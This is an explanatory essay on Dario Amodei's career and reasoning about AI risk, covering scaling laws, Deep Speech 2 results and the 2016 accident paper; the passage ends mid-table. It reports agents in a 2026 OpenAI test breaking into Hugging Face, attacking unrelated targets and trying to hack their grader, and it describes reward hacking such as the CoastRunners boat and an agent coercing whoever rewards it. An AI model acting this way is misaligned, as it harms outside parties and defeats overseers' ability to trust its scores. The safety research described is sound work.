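# Dario Amodei's views on AI risk, from speech recognition researcher to head of Anthropic

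## Who Dario Amodei is and the ideas needed to follow his argument

Dario Amodei is an American AI researcher and the chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. In September 2025 he put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, as Axios reported in *Amodei on AI* (2025). Anthropic builds the kind of systems that worry him, and it has competed closely with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, since it launched Claude in early 2023. Amodei owes the public an explanation for building AI despite the risk he sees, and he has offered one in pieces over about ten years.

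### Career

Amodei came to AI from physics by way of biology. Born in San Francisco in 1983, he started college at Caltech, graduated from Stanford and completed a doctorate in physics at Princeton, with a focus on biophysics, according to Princeton University's *Time magazine's TIME100 artificial intelligence list honors six Princetonians* (2023). *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Kantrowitz, 2025), a profile based on more than two dozen interviews, describes his years at Princeton in Michael Berry's retina laboratory. He was dissatisfied with the existing instruments for measuring the retina's signals, so he co-invented a better one. He then took a research post at Stanford's medical school. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei* page, he studied the proteins of the cell there and searched for cancer biomarkers, which are measurable signs of the disease.

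| Dates | Place | Work |
|---|---|---|
| To 2011 | Caltech, Stanford, Princeton | Physics, then a doctorate on the behaviour of neural circuits |
| After 2011, to 2014 | Stanford School of Medicine | Research on proteins and cancer |
| November 2014 to about late 2015 | Baidu, the Chinese search company | Speech recognition, in a team under Andrew Ng |
| About late 2015 to 2016 | Google Brain, Google's AI research division | Ten months; co-wrote a paper on AI accidents |
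| 2016 to December 2020 | OpenAI | Safety research, then the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3; vice president of research |
| 2021 on | Anthropic | Co-founder and chief executive |
| 19 November 2026 | Nasdaq stock exchange | Anthropic's shares begin trading |

The year of Amodei's doctorate comes from The Daily Princetonian's *‘Very sharp, very ambitious’* (2026), which lists him in the graduate class of 2011. Kantrowitz gives the month Amodei joined Baidu, where he watched speech recognition improve steadily as the models grew. He probably left Baidu in late 2015, since The Standard's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a profile by the news agency AFP, describes a "short year" there, and Kantrowitz writes that he spent ten months at Google before moving to OpenAI in 2016. Amodei later left OpenAI over how seriously its leaders took the technology. Kantrowitz dates this departure to December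 2020, and Amodei himself said "the end of 2020" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview from 2025. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) confirms the year Anthropic was founded and the day of its stock-market listing, which valued the company at around $1.5 trillion.

Baidu almost did not hire Amodei. Gregory Diamos, who was already on the team, told AFP that an application from a physicist and biologist at first seemed "completely irrelevant" to him. Diamos changed his mind after reading the code Amodei had written for a computational chemistry project.

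### Why he says he entered the field

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that he began as a biologist looking for better treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected him and his family. He says he moved into AI in 2014 because recent progress had convinced him that it would become the most effective way to speed up that work. In an essay from two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

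Kantrowitz reports that Amodei's father, Riccardo, a leathersmith, died in 2006 after a long illness, and that Amodei then moved from theoretical physics to biology. Within four years, a new treatment allowed doctors to cure 95% of cases of the illness, which had previously killed half its patients. Later, at Stanford, Amodei thought the biology of cancer was "beyond human scale". Understanding it would take hundreds or thousands of researchers, and he thought machine learning might one day do their work.

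This history gives him a reason to count delay as a harm in his argument about risk. If a cure arrives four years late, people die in the meantime, and the same is true if the technology that would have found the cure arrives late. When critics call him a "doomer" who wants to slow things down, he responds by pointing to his father's death.

He wrote both essays in 2026, some twelve years after the decision they explain. He had told the story publicly at least once before, in a July 2025 podcast interview that Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, but he was already a chief executive defending his reputation. Other people's memories of the earlier years are therefore useful. Berry, his adviser at Princeton, told AFP that Amodei wanted skills that might later allow him to cure diseases. Olivier Marre, who worked with him on the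 retinal device, remembered him as ambitious and said he had never seen in him "a strong moral or ethical quest". A third person, whom AFP does not name, said the turning point came when Amodei became interested in both AI and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI among the largest risks. Anthropic replied that he does not identify as part of that community.

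Amodei has also given a different account of how he became interested in AI. In an interview that appeared in Spanish as Búsqueda's *Dario Amodei, líder de Anthropic*, he traces his interest to *The Singularity Is Near*, by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and its central idea that exponential growth in computing power would eventually lead to human-level AI. He dates that inspiration to around 2005, before his father died. The two accounts can both be true, since a person may find an idea exciting for years before seeing a use for it. Amodei spent years on biomedical work before he had a company to promote, which is good evidence for the biomedical motive, but it was probably not his only motive.

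### Neural networks and frontier models

Amodei's hopes and fears about AI concern one kind of software, the neural network. A neural network is a very large mathematical function. It takes in numbers, which can encode a text, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs other numbers. The output depends on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers inside it. A large language model such as Claude has billions of weights. Before training, they are random, so the output is noise.

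Training adjusts the weights a little at a time. For a language model, a program takes a passage of text, hides the next word, and has the network assign a probability to every word that could come next. Suppose the correct word gets a probability of 0.2. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 1.61; a network that had given the correct word a probability of 1 would have an error of zero. Calculus then shows, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and how steeply. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that helps:

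new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error for that weight)

After the step, the correct word might get a probability of 0.25, which lowers the error to about 1.39. The program repeats this over a huge amount of text. In later rounds, it rewards the network for answers that people or other programs rate highly, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

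Engineers do not write rules for translating French or finding a fault in a computer program. A model gains those abilities as its weights are adjusted, which is why Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that "we grow them more than we build them". The phrase understates the developers' role a little, since they choose the text, the measure of error and the rewards. But they do not choose the weights one by one, and they cannot tell from the weights what the finished model will do. Amodei said in the same interview that developers can test a model before release and still not truly know what it is capable of until a million people are using it. Engineers can prove mathematically that a certain fault will never occur in some ordinary software, but Amodei knows of no such proof for these models.

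A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. GPT-3, which Amodei's team at OpenAI finished in 2020, was a frontier model then and is far behind the frontier now. Frontier models have also become more expensive to train. Amodei recalled that he and his colleagues first measured the benefits of scale on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and that they expected the trend to hold for models that cost as much as $10 billion.

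Sums like these limit how many companies can build frontier models. In 2025 Amodei counted three to five that could, all of them American until DeepSeek, a Chinese company, caught up. He thinks each company's conduct matters, partly because there are so few of them. In his November essay, he writes that developers and governments can change the size of the risk through their choices, and he rejects the picture of a dice roll with fixed odds.

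### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse means people using a working AI system for destructive or oppressive ends. Amodei's standard example is an untrained person who wants to make a biological weapon, asks a model how, and follows the instructions. In the 2025 interview he estimated that a model able to give such help, with no safeguards, would raise the number of people capable of acts this destructive from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions. The model in this example does what its user wants, so protecting against misuse means training it to refuse and guarding it against thieves who would remove the refusals. Refusing only the dangerous requests is hard because a virology student may ask nearly the same question for coursework.

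Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on a large number of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Amodei says they attacked targets that were unrelated to the task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and that they tried to hack the "grader", the program that scored their performance. He adds that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries about a group of agents with the same aims and greater abilities.

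A break-in by misaligned agents may look the same to the company under attack as one by criminals with an AI tool. The two differ in whose aim the attack serves, and that determines which protection can work. A filter that screens users for bad intentions would not have flagged OpenAI's test, because the people who set it had none. For protection against misalignment, Amodei looks to more careful training, methods for seeing what a model is computing internally, and developers who will hold a model back when something seems wrong. Public debate often treats the two dangers as one. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), calls "doom" a catch-all for both bad actors with powerful AI and systems that slip out of human control. A single percentage for doom does not show how much of the risk a speaker assigns to each.

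### What the evidence can show

The oldest evidence of Amodei's views on AI risk is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 research paper on AI accidents that he wrote with several colleagues. It shows that he was working on the subject about five years before he began running Anthropic. It is less useful for judging how worried he was, because co-authors have to agree on the wording and researchers tend to leave their hunches out of published papers.

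His July 2023 testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee is also public and dated, and a witness who asks lawmakers to act can expect them to remember the request. But he testified as the head of a company that any new law would bind. His prepared statement shows what he was willing to defend in front of legislators, which may be narrower than what he believes.

Amodei is less prepared in interviews, and someone else chooses the questions, which can make his answers harder to interpret. When an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", which Axios explains as the chance that AI destroys humanity, he said he hated the term and then gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That could include outcomes well short of extinction.

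The essays Amodei publishes under his own name are the best source for his full reasoning, but they are also the source most closely tied to his position as head of Anthropic. He published the first essay on pacing about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Common Dreams (2026) dates the second to 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the seven founders' combined holding at about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. It is hard to say which way a reader should correct for this interest, because talk of danger can advertise a product's power but can also lead to regulation that costs its maker money.

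Readers can check some of the essays' claims against older documents. Amodei writes in the November essay that he was involved in work on AI's risks as early as 2016, and the paper from that year confirms this. He also writes that the question of whether to work in the field at all haunted him at the time, but the essay gives no evidence for this beyond his own account.

Some critics would set the essays aside. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal think tank LawAI, called the November essay very good but said that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions", by which he meant its lobbying. That seems a fair test of the company, but it is a less direct test of what Amodei believes, since many people shape a company's lobbying. A chief executive can mean what he writes and still lose the argument inside his firm, or choose not to raise it there.

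## What speech recognition taught him about scale

Amodei expects AI to become powerful enough to be dangerous because he believes the scaling hypothesis, the claim that larger models, more data and more computing power keep producing more capable systems without new basic ideas. He says he first noticed this pattern while working on Baidu's speech recognition team. The team published its measurements in December 2015, so readers can check his later memories against them.

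### From sound to text

Most speech recognisers of the time were chains of hand-built parts. One part extracted features from the sound, others modelled the sounds of the language and the pronunciation of its words, and another adjusted for the speaker. Many of these parts worked badly in a new language or a noisy room. Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Speech 2*, replaced most of the chain with one neural network, which they trained on recordings and their transcripts. Their system works in five steps:

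1. A program cuts the recording into short slices of time and measures the power of the sound in each band of frequencies. This gives a grid of numbers called a spectrogram.
2. The network's first layers slide small filters over the grid to pick out local patterns. The best English version had three such layers.
3. Seven recurrent layers then read the sequence forwards and backwards, so that the network can use the sounds before and after each moment.
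4. The last layer gives a probability, at each time step, to every letter, the space, the apostrophe and a "blank" that stands for no new character. (The best English version used pairs of letters.)
5. A search program looks for the transcript with the best overall score, which combines the network's probabilities with those of a separate language model trained only on text.

A transcript gives the words of a recording but not when each letter occurs, which makes training harder. The team solved this with a method called connectionist temporal classification. For the word "cat", the network might output c, c, blank, a, t over five steps, or c, a, a, blank, t. Merging repeated letters and then removing blanks turns both into "cat". The method adds up the probabilities of all sequences that become "cat", and the error is the negative logarithm of that total.

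Deep Speech 2 paired its main network with a separate language model in the fifth step. On recordings held back from training, a nine-layer version got 14.93% of words wrong without the language model and 9.52% with it. The language model helped a five-layer version more, cutting its error from 27.79% to 14.39%. Amodei and colleagues suspected that the deeper network had learned more English from the speech itself. The same design also worked for Mandarin, with about 6,000 characters in place of the letters and no rules for tones or pronunciation.

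Amodei is listed first on the paper, but a footnote says the 34 authors appear in alphabetical order, so his position doesn't indicate how much he contributed. The conference version from about six months later (Amodei, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2016) lists 69 authors. A speaker biography in Microsoft Research's *Fireside Chat with Dario Amodei*, from his years at OpenAI, says he "helped to lead" the project.

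### Ten times the data

The team measured accuracy by word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a percentage of the words spoken. To find out how much the amount of data mattered, they trained a network of 68 million weights on random samples of their English recordings and tested each version on ordinary and noisy speech.

| Hours of training data | Error, ordinary speech (%) | Error, noisy speech (%) |
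|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23 | 50.97 |
| 1,200 | 13.80 | 22.99 |
| 2,400 | 11.65 | 20.41 |
| 6,000 | 9.51 | 15.90 |
| 12,000 | 8.46 | 13.59 |

Between 1,200 and 12,000 hours, the error on ordinary speech falls from 13.80% to 8.46%. Since 8.46 ÷ 13.80 is about 0.613, ten times the data removed about 39% of the errors. Amodei and colleagues put the fall at roughly 40% for each factor of ten and called the relationship a power law:

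error = constant × hours^(−b)

Under this formula, ten times as many hours of speech multiplies the error by 10^(−b). Setting that factor equal to 0.613 gives b = −log₁₀(0.613), or about 0.21. With this exponent, the formula predicts errors of 11.9% at 2,400 hours and 9.8% at 6,000, close to what the team measured. If the formula held for another factor of ten, 120,000 hours would reduce the error to about 5.2%.

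The smallest sample fits less well. From 120 to 1,200 hours the error fell by 53%, an exponent of 0.33, but a pure power law would have the same exponent throughout. The curve may flatten partly because the network stayed the same size while the data grew a hundredfold. In a separate test on one type of network, the team increased the number of weights from 18 million to 100 million, and the error fell from 10.59% to 7.78%. Five points are weak evidence for a law, but a newcomer who saw them could reasonably conclude that more data and a bigger network would keep helping for a while.

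### The comparison with human transcribers

The team also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to transcribe the same test recordings. Two workers transcribed each clip, and the team kept the better transcript.

| Test set | Deep Speech 2 error (%) | Human error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal articles, 1992 set | 3.60 | 5.03 |
| Wall Street Journal articles, 1993 set | 4.98 | 8.08 |
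| Audiobooks, "clean" set | 5.33 | 5.83 |
| Audiobooks, "other" set | 13.25 | 12.69 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.55 | 4.85 |
| Commonwealth accents | 13.56 | 8.15 |
| European accents | 17.55 | 12.76 |
| Indian accents | 22.44 | 22.15 |
| News text, no noise | 3.34 | 3.46 |
| News text, real noise | 21.79 | 11.84 |
| News text, simulated noise | 45.05 | 31.33 |

The system made fewer errors than humans on four of the eleven test sets, all of them clear readings of prepared text. Humans did better on the other seven, narrowly for Indian accents and by a wide margin in the real noise of buses, cafés and streets. In Mandarin, the system's error rate on 250 short recordings was 5.7%, against 9.7% for one person. On 100 recordings, its error rate was only slightly lower than that of five people working together (3.7% against 4.0%). The Microsoft Research biography calls Deep Speech 2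 "human-level", which is fair only for clean read speech. The paper ends with the team's forecast that a single system that beat humans in most settings was "imminently achievable".

### From speech to language

In a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei recalls looking at Baidu's speech network and wondering what would happen if the team gave it more layers and data. He says the models kept improving but that he "didn't measure things precisely in those days". The team did measure them precisely, and the paper he co-authored reported a power law while he was still new to the field. At first he thought the pattern might be a quirk of speech recognition.

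He gives some of the credit to his assignment. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), that Baidu had simply asked for the best possible speech recogniser and supplied plenty of data and processors. A young academic would have needed a clever new idea to make a name. Shortly before OpenAI began, he met Ilya Sutskever, one of its future founders, who told him that the models "just want to learn". Amodei took this to mean that the pattern was general, and he says he then saw it in robotics and in Dota, a video game. In a 2016 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said he had done research on vision and language as well as speech, which partly supports this account.

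Baidu's researchers later tested the idea without him. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) found that error fell as a power law with more data in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. Two of them, Sharan Narang and Gregory Diamos, had worked on Deep Speech 2. The team also found that better model designs lowered the error without changing the exponent, so each doubling of the data still reduced the error by the same proportion.

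Amodei had put a similar thought into a document he called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it to Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from February 2026. Its claim is that clever techniques matter little and that about seven things matter a lot:

- the amount of raw computing power;
- the quantity of data;
- the quality and breadth of the data;
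- the length of training;
- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next word or reaching a goal;
- two conditions, which he groups together, that keep the calculations numerically stable.

He dates the document to 2017 but says GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, had just come out. OpenAI published GPT-1 in 2018, so he may have seen early results or misremembered the year.

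GPT-1 mattered to him because it showed that a little extra training could adapt a text predictor to other tasks. It had learned from a narrow body of fiction, though, and did not generalise well to other kinds of text. For GPT-2, his team used a much broader source, web pages that Reddit users had linked to. He remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a rough form of linear regression that nobody had trained it to do. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern notes that GPT-3, which followed in 2020, was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network, and that most observers, Gwern included, had expected the benefits of size to run out.

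Amodei has given somewhat different accounts of when he became convinced about scaling. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said it happened between 2014 and 2017. He told the investment firm a16z that GPT-2 convinced him in 2019, but he told Patel in 2026 that in 2019 he still gave the idea only even odds. The last account seems the most believable because it is the least flattering to someone known for recognizing scaling early.

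### The scaling laws of 2020

A scaling law is a measured regularity by which a model's error falls as a power of its size, data or computing power. The best-known ones for language come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research at OpenAI, and the list of contributions credits Amodei, the last of ten authors, with guidance throughout the project. The team trained models with as few as 768 weights and as many as 1.5 billion. When data and training time were plentiful, the error followed this formula:

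L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

N is the number of weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. L is the average error, on the usual logarithmic measure, in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the formula gives an error of about 2.30, which corresponds to a typical probability of 10% for the correct token. With 15 billion weights, the error drops to about 1.93 and the probability rises to about 14%.

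The formulas for data and computing power have the same shape, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050. Ten times the data therefore cuts the error by about 20%, and ten times the computing power, if the developer uses it well, by about 11%. These are steep prices. Halving the error through computing power alone would take 2^(1/0.050), or about a million times as much. (The speech exponent of 0.21 is not comparable, because word error rate counts mistaken words, while L averages logarithms of probabilities.)

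The three resources have to grow together. Amodei compares this to a chemical reaction that stops when one ingredient runs out. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid a penalty in performance. They found that the network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference within a wide range.

Nobody has a settled explanation for why the curves are so smooth. Amodei guesses, in what he calls pure speculation, that language contains a few very common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones. A small network learns that sentences need verbs, a larger one learns which sentences make sense, and a still larger one learns what makes a paragraph coherent. If the patterns become rarer gradually, the gains from larger networks will also shrink gradually.

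Kaplan and colleagues also worked out that their laws must eventually fail. Language is partly unpredictable, so the error cannot fall to zero, and at large scales their formulas for data and computing power contradict each other. They expected this to happen at around a trillion weights and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. Amodei said in February 2026 that training now uses trillions of tokens and still brings gains. Models have therefore kept improving in the range where the 2020 team expected its formulas to fail, but those formulas can no longer be used to predict the gains.

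### From scale to risk

Amodei explained the step from these curves to danger at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025. If the trends continued, he and his colleagues reasoned, the models would have huge effects on the economy and serious implications for national security. The models were also hard to predict and control, so their makers had to build them with great care. The argument has two premises and two conclusions:

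1. The capability of AI systems grows predictably with the resources that go into them.
2. Those resources will keep growing.
3. So systems abler than people will arrive soon.
4. So their dangers need work now.

The first premise refers to "capability", but the scaling laws predict error on the next token, and low error is not in itself what people fear. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower error would mean better performance on useful tasks, and they warned that smooth improvement in error can hide sudden changes in what a model can do. Amodei likewise told Patel in 2023 that the average error is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, but that it is very hard to predict when a model will learn arithmetic or programming. He compared this to the weather, where averages are easier to predict than conditions on a particular day.

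Some of the suddenness comes from how researchers measure performance. Amodei says that a model's probability of giving the right answer to a sum may rise from one in a million to one in a thousand long before it starts answering correctly. A test that counts only correct answers would not show that rise.

The case for the first premise therefore rests mostly on the record of past models. In 2024 Amodei pointed to SWE-bench, a test of real software engineering tasks, on which the best score had risen from 3 or 4% to about 50% in ten months. Such scores need careful interpretation, because OpenAI audited a version of SWE-bench in February 2026 and found faulty tests and problems that models had already seen in training. Amodei says that "nothing but inductive inference" supports the expectation that the next two years will resemble the last ten. That seems right, so the premise is well supported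 but uncertain.

Amodei now applies his view that scale improves models to reinforcement learning, the training that follows next-word prediction, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. In the February 2026 interview, he said that he sees the same scaling there, with scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rising by a similar amount each time the amount of training is multiplied by a fixed factor. Patel objected that there was no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning. He also raised an objection he associated with the AI researcher Rich Sutton, that a system that truly learned as humans do would not need special practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet.

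Amodei conceded part of this. He called it a puzzle that models read trillions of words, far more than any person does, but said it probably does not matter. He suggested that training falls somewhere between human evolution and human learning, because a model starts from random weights, unlike a baby's brain. He said the practice environments serve the same purpose as the broad web data used to train GPT-2, since developers want general skill and cannot cover every task. He still has doubts about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He sees skill spreading to such work from checkable tasks, but allows that it may not spread fully.

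The second premise is a stronger assumption than it seems, because with exponents this small, steady additions of computing power achieve little and resources have to multiply. The computing power of the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2017, according to research that the podcast Clearer Thinking credits partly to the researcher Danny Hernandez. Amodei told the Council in 2025 that spending on models was growing at a similar rate, while the cost of reaching any given level of ability fell about fourfold a year. Spending cannot keep that pace for long, since tenfold annual growth from the roughly $1 billion he estimated for frontier models in 2024 would reach $1 trillion in 2027.

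Data could also run short. In 2023 Amodei thought it would not, but said it might be better if it did. He expects developers to get around a shortage with data that models generate themselves. He gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. But Go is a favourable case because it has clear rules and a winner. Even if the first premise were true, a shortage of money, chips or data would slow progress, as would a political decision to limit any of them.

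Even if both premises hold, they do not directly show that AI will become more capable than people, or that it will do so soon. A curve of prediction error does not show where human ability lies. Amodei's instinct is that progress has no ceiling below the human level, and that the room for improvement above it varies by field. He sees a lot of room in biology but perhaps little in speech, where there is a limit to how clearly any listener can hear. Deep Speech 2 had already beaten its human transcribers in a quiet room but did much worse than they did in a noisy one. He admits that he once expected models to cross the human range all at once, and that they have instead crossed it at different times for different tasks. In the February 2026 interview he nevertheless gave a 90% chance that AI would match "a country of geniuses" within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining doubt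 to shocks such as a war over Taiwan's chip factories, and the rest to tasks that are hard to check.

The last step also assumes that models do not become well behaved simply by becoming more capable. Amodei defended this assumption to Patel in 2023. He said that training on text teaches a model to predict what comes next, so its job is "facts not values", and nothing in the data settles what the model's own values should be. This is a reason to expect the danger to grow with scale, but it does not establish how large the danger is. Andrew Ng, who led the Baidu team and shared the belief in scale, did not draw the same conclusion about risk.

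The call for early safety work is still easier to defend than the timetable. It does not require certainty, and if abilities are hard to predict, a dangerous one could arrive with little warning. Some of what researchers learn now should also carry over to future systems, because the scaling hypothesis implies that developers will build them much as they build today's, only larger. This partly answers the objection that nobody can make systems safe before they exist. Amodei acted before he was sure of the argument. He was writing about AI accidents in 2016, three years before he gave scaling even odds.

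## The 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning

Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents with Olah and colleagues during his ten months at Google Brain. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes five ways a machine-learning system could do harm that its designers never intended.

The paper had six authors: Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman of OpenAI. A note credits Amodei and Olah with equal contributions, so his being listed first means more than it did on Deep Speech 2. The authors thank the Google Brain team for encouraging them to publish. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog on 22 June, in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. By 21 December Amodei was writing for OpenAI's website, so he changed employers between those dates.

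### Why the authors avoided superintelligence

The paper defines an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from machine learning systems" when their designers give them the wrong objective, train them carelessly or make some other error in building them. The designers have a task in mind, but the system does something else that causes harm.

Public discussion of such accidents at the time centred on superintelligence, meaning AI far abler than any human, the subject of a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Amodei and his co-authors thought that extreme scenarios led to imprecise speculation and that people could discuss accidents productively without them. Olah called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative", but the group knew it well. Their paper cites Bostrom's book and thanks Toby Ord and Holden Karnofsky, two prominent effective altruists,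 and Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on the dangers of advanced AI. They probably chose to write about ordinary machine learning partly to reach engineers who found superintelligence far-fetched but could still run an experiment on a robot.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" bases its case for starting safety research early on three trends. Researchers were making more use of reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through rewards. Agents and their surroundings were becoming more complex, which left more room for unexpected behaviour. Systems were also gaining autonomy. A speech recogniser that mishears a word does little damage, but a system that runs an industrial plant can do harm before anyone steps in. The argument depends only on developers continuing to give machines more to do without supervision, not on a scaling law or a date for human-level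 AI, so it was easier to accept in 2016 than the argument from scale.

To illustrate the five problems, the authors imagine a robot that cleans an office.

### Side effects

A negative side effect is damage to something the objective does not mention. Suppose a robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. If knocking the vase over saves even a second, the robot will probably do it. The designers can add a penalty for breaking vases, but they would also need penalties for damaging walls, shorting sockets and harming anything else in the building.

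The paper's main proposal is a general penalty for changing the environment:

reward = reward for the task − (penalty rate × change to the environment)

It is hard to decide how to measure the change. If the program compares the room with its state at the start, the robot loses reward whenever anyone else moves something, which gives it a reason to stop them. The program could instead compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot stood still. But standing still is not always harmless, for instance when the robot is carrying something heavy. The result also depends on how the program describes the room, since a spinning fan may count as one constant state or as endless change.

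Another option is to penalise the robot's power to affect its surroundings, so that it would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. An existing measure, empowerment, gives in bits how much an agent's choice of actions can determine what happens next. It does not account for the size of the effect. A button that cuts the electricity to a million homes counts as one bit at most, because the agent can only press it or not press it. A robot that loses reward for having options might also break the vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

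*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested testing such ideas in toy worlds full of obstacles. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small test worlds for this and related problems and tried two standard learning agents in them. Both learned to collect the visible reward well but did badly on a separate measure of what the designers wanted. This was expected, because neither agent had a mechanism for dealing with the problem.

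### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. The cleaning robot could close its eyes if it were rewarded for seeing no mess, or make more messes if it were rewarded for each one it cleaned up.

Amodei and his co-authors traced the problem to six general causes, in answer to the view that each case is just one designer's blunder. One cause is that a robot sees the office only through its sensors, so designers have to reward what it sees. Another is Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Heavy use of bleach may normally go with a clean office, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. The most worrying cause is that every reward comes from some physical thing, such as a sensor or a person, and a capable enough agent could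 tamper with it. In one of its few alarming phrases, the paper warns that when a person gives the reward, the agent would have an incentive "to coerce or harm them".

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists ten possible remedies and points out weaknesses in most of them. A second AI system could search for behaviour that scores well but that a person would rate badly, though this checker would have to be more capable than the agent it checks. Designers could cap the reward, but the robot could still reach the cap with its eyes closed. They could also plant a tempting flaw as a trip wire and shut the agent down if it exploits it, but a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and cheat elsewhere. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei remembers a "lack of easy answers" at this time, which matches the paper's statement that "fully solving this problem seems very difficult".

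Within months, Jack Clark and Amodei described a real example in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). An agent had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players understand that they should finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The team assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

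Small rewards along the way make a task easier to learn, but they can also change which strategy is best (DeepMind, 2020). In CoastRunners, the points made circling a better strategy than finishing the race. The example is persuasive because the team found it by accident while preparing a test of racing games. But it involves only one agent in one game, and Clark and Amodei do not say how often other agents did the same.

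They suggested three ways to avoid the problem: have the agent imitate human players, let people rate its attempts, or train it on many similar games so that it learns that the goal of a race is to finish. They noted that the last could also fail, because an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor even where it is serious.

A later theorem suggests that more careful scoring alone cannot remove the risk. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 conference paper, calls two reward functions "unhackable" if no change in behaviour can raise one and lower the other. When an agent may choose among all possible strategies, including ones that act partly at random, a pair is unhackable only if one of the rewards is the same whatever the agent does, which makes that reward useless for training. However, useful unhackable pairs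 do exist when the agent has only a limited set of strategies, and the theorem does not show how likely an agent is to find a harmful one.

### Scalable oversight and the 2017 experiment

Scalable oversight is the problem of getting the right behaviour from a system when its designers can recognise good work but checking it often is impractical. The cleaning robot, for example, should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone, and it cannot ask everyone in the office about every object.

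"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed showing the agent its true reward in only a small share of cases and letting it learn signs of success that are easier to check for the rest. A cleaning robot might learn that visible dirt usually predicts an unhappy user. But the sign is imperfect, and a robot that tries too hard to reduce visible dirt will sweep it under the rug, which is another case of reward hacking. Amodei and his coauthors hoped that occasional thorough checks would remove the incentive for such tricks.

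Amodei helped to test a version of this idea the following year at OpenAI, with colleagues there and at DeepMind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents that never saw the real score of the task. The method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts in a game or a simulated robot body and learns to raise a predicted reward, which a separate neural network (the reward model) supplies.
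2. A person watches pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. The reward model adjusts its weights to agree with the person's choices.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number, and the total for the clip determines how likely a person is to prefer it:

probability of preferring clip A = e^(total for A) ÷ (e^(total for A) + e^(total for B))

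If the totals are 2 and 1, the model gives clip A a probability of about 73%. Training then works as it does for a language model. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the clip the person prefers, which is about 0.31 for A and 1.31 for B. The team also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the real score |
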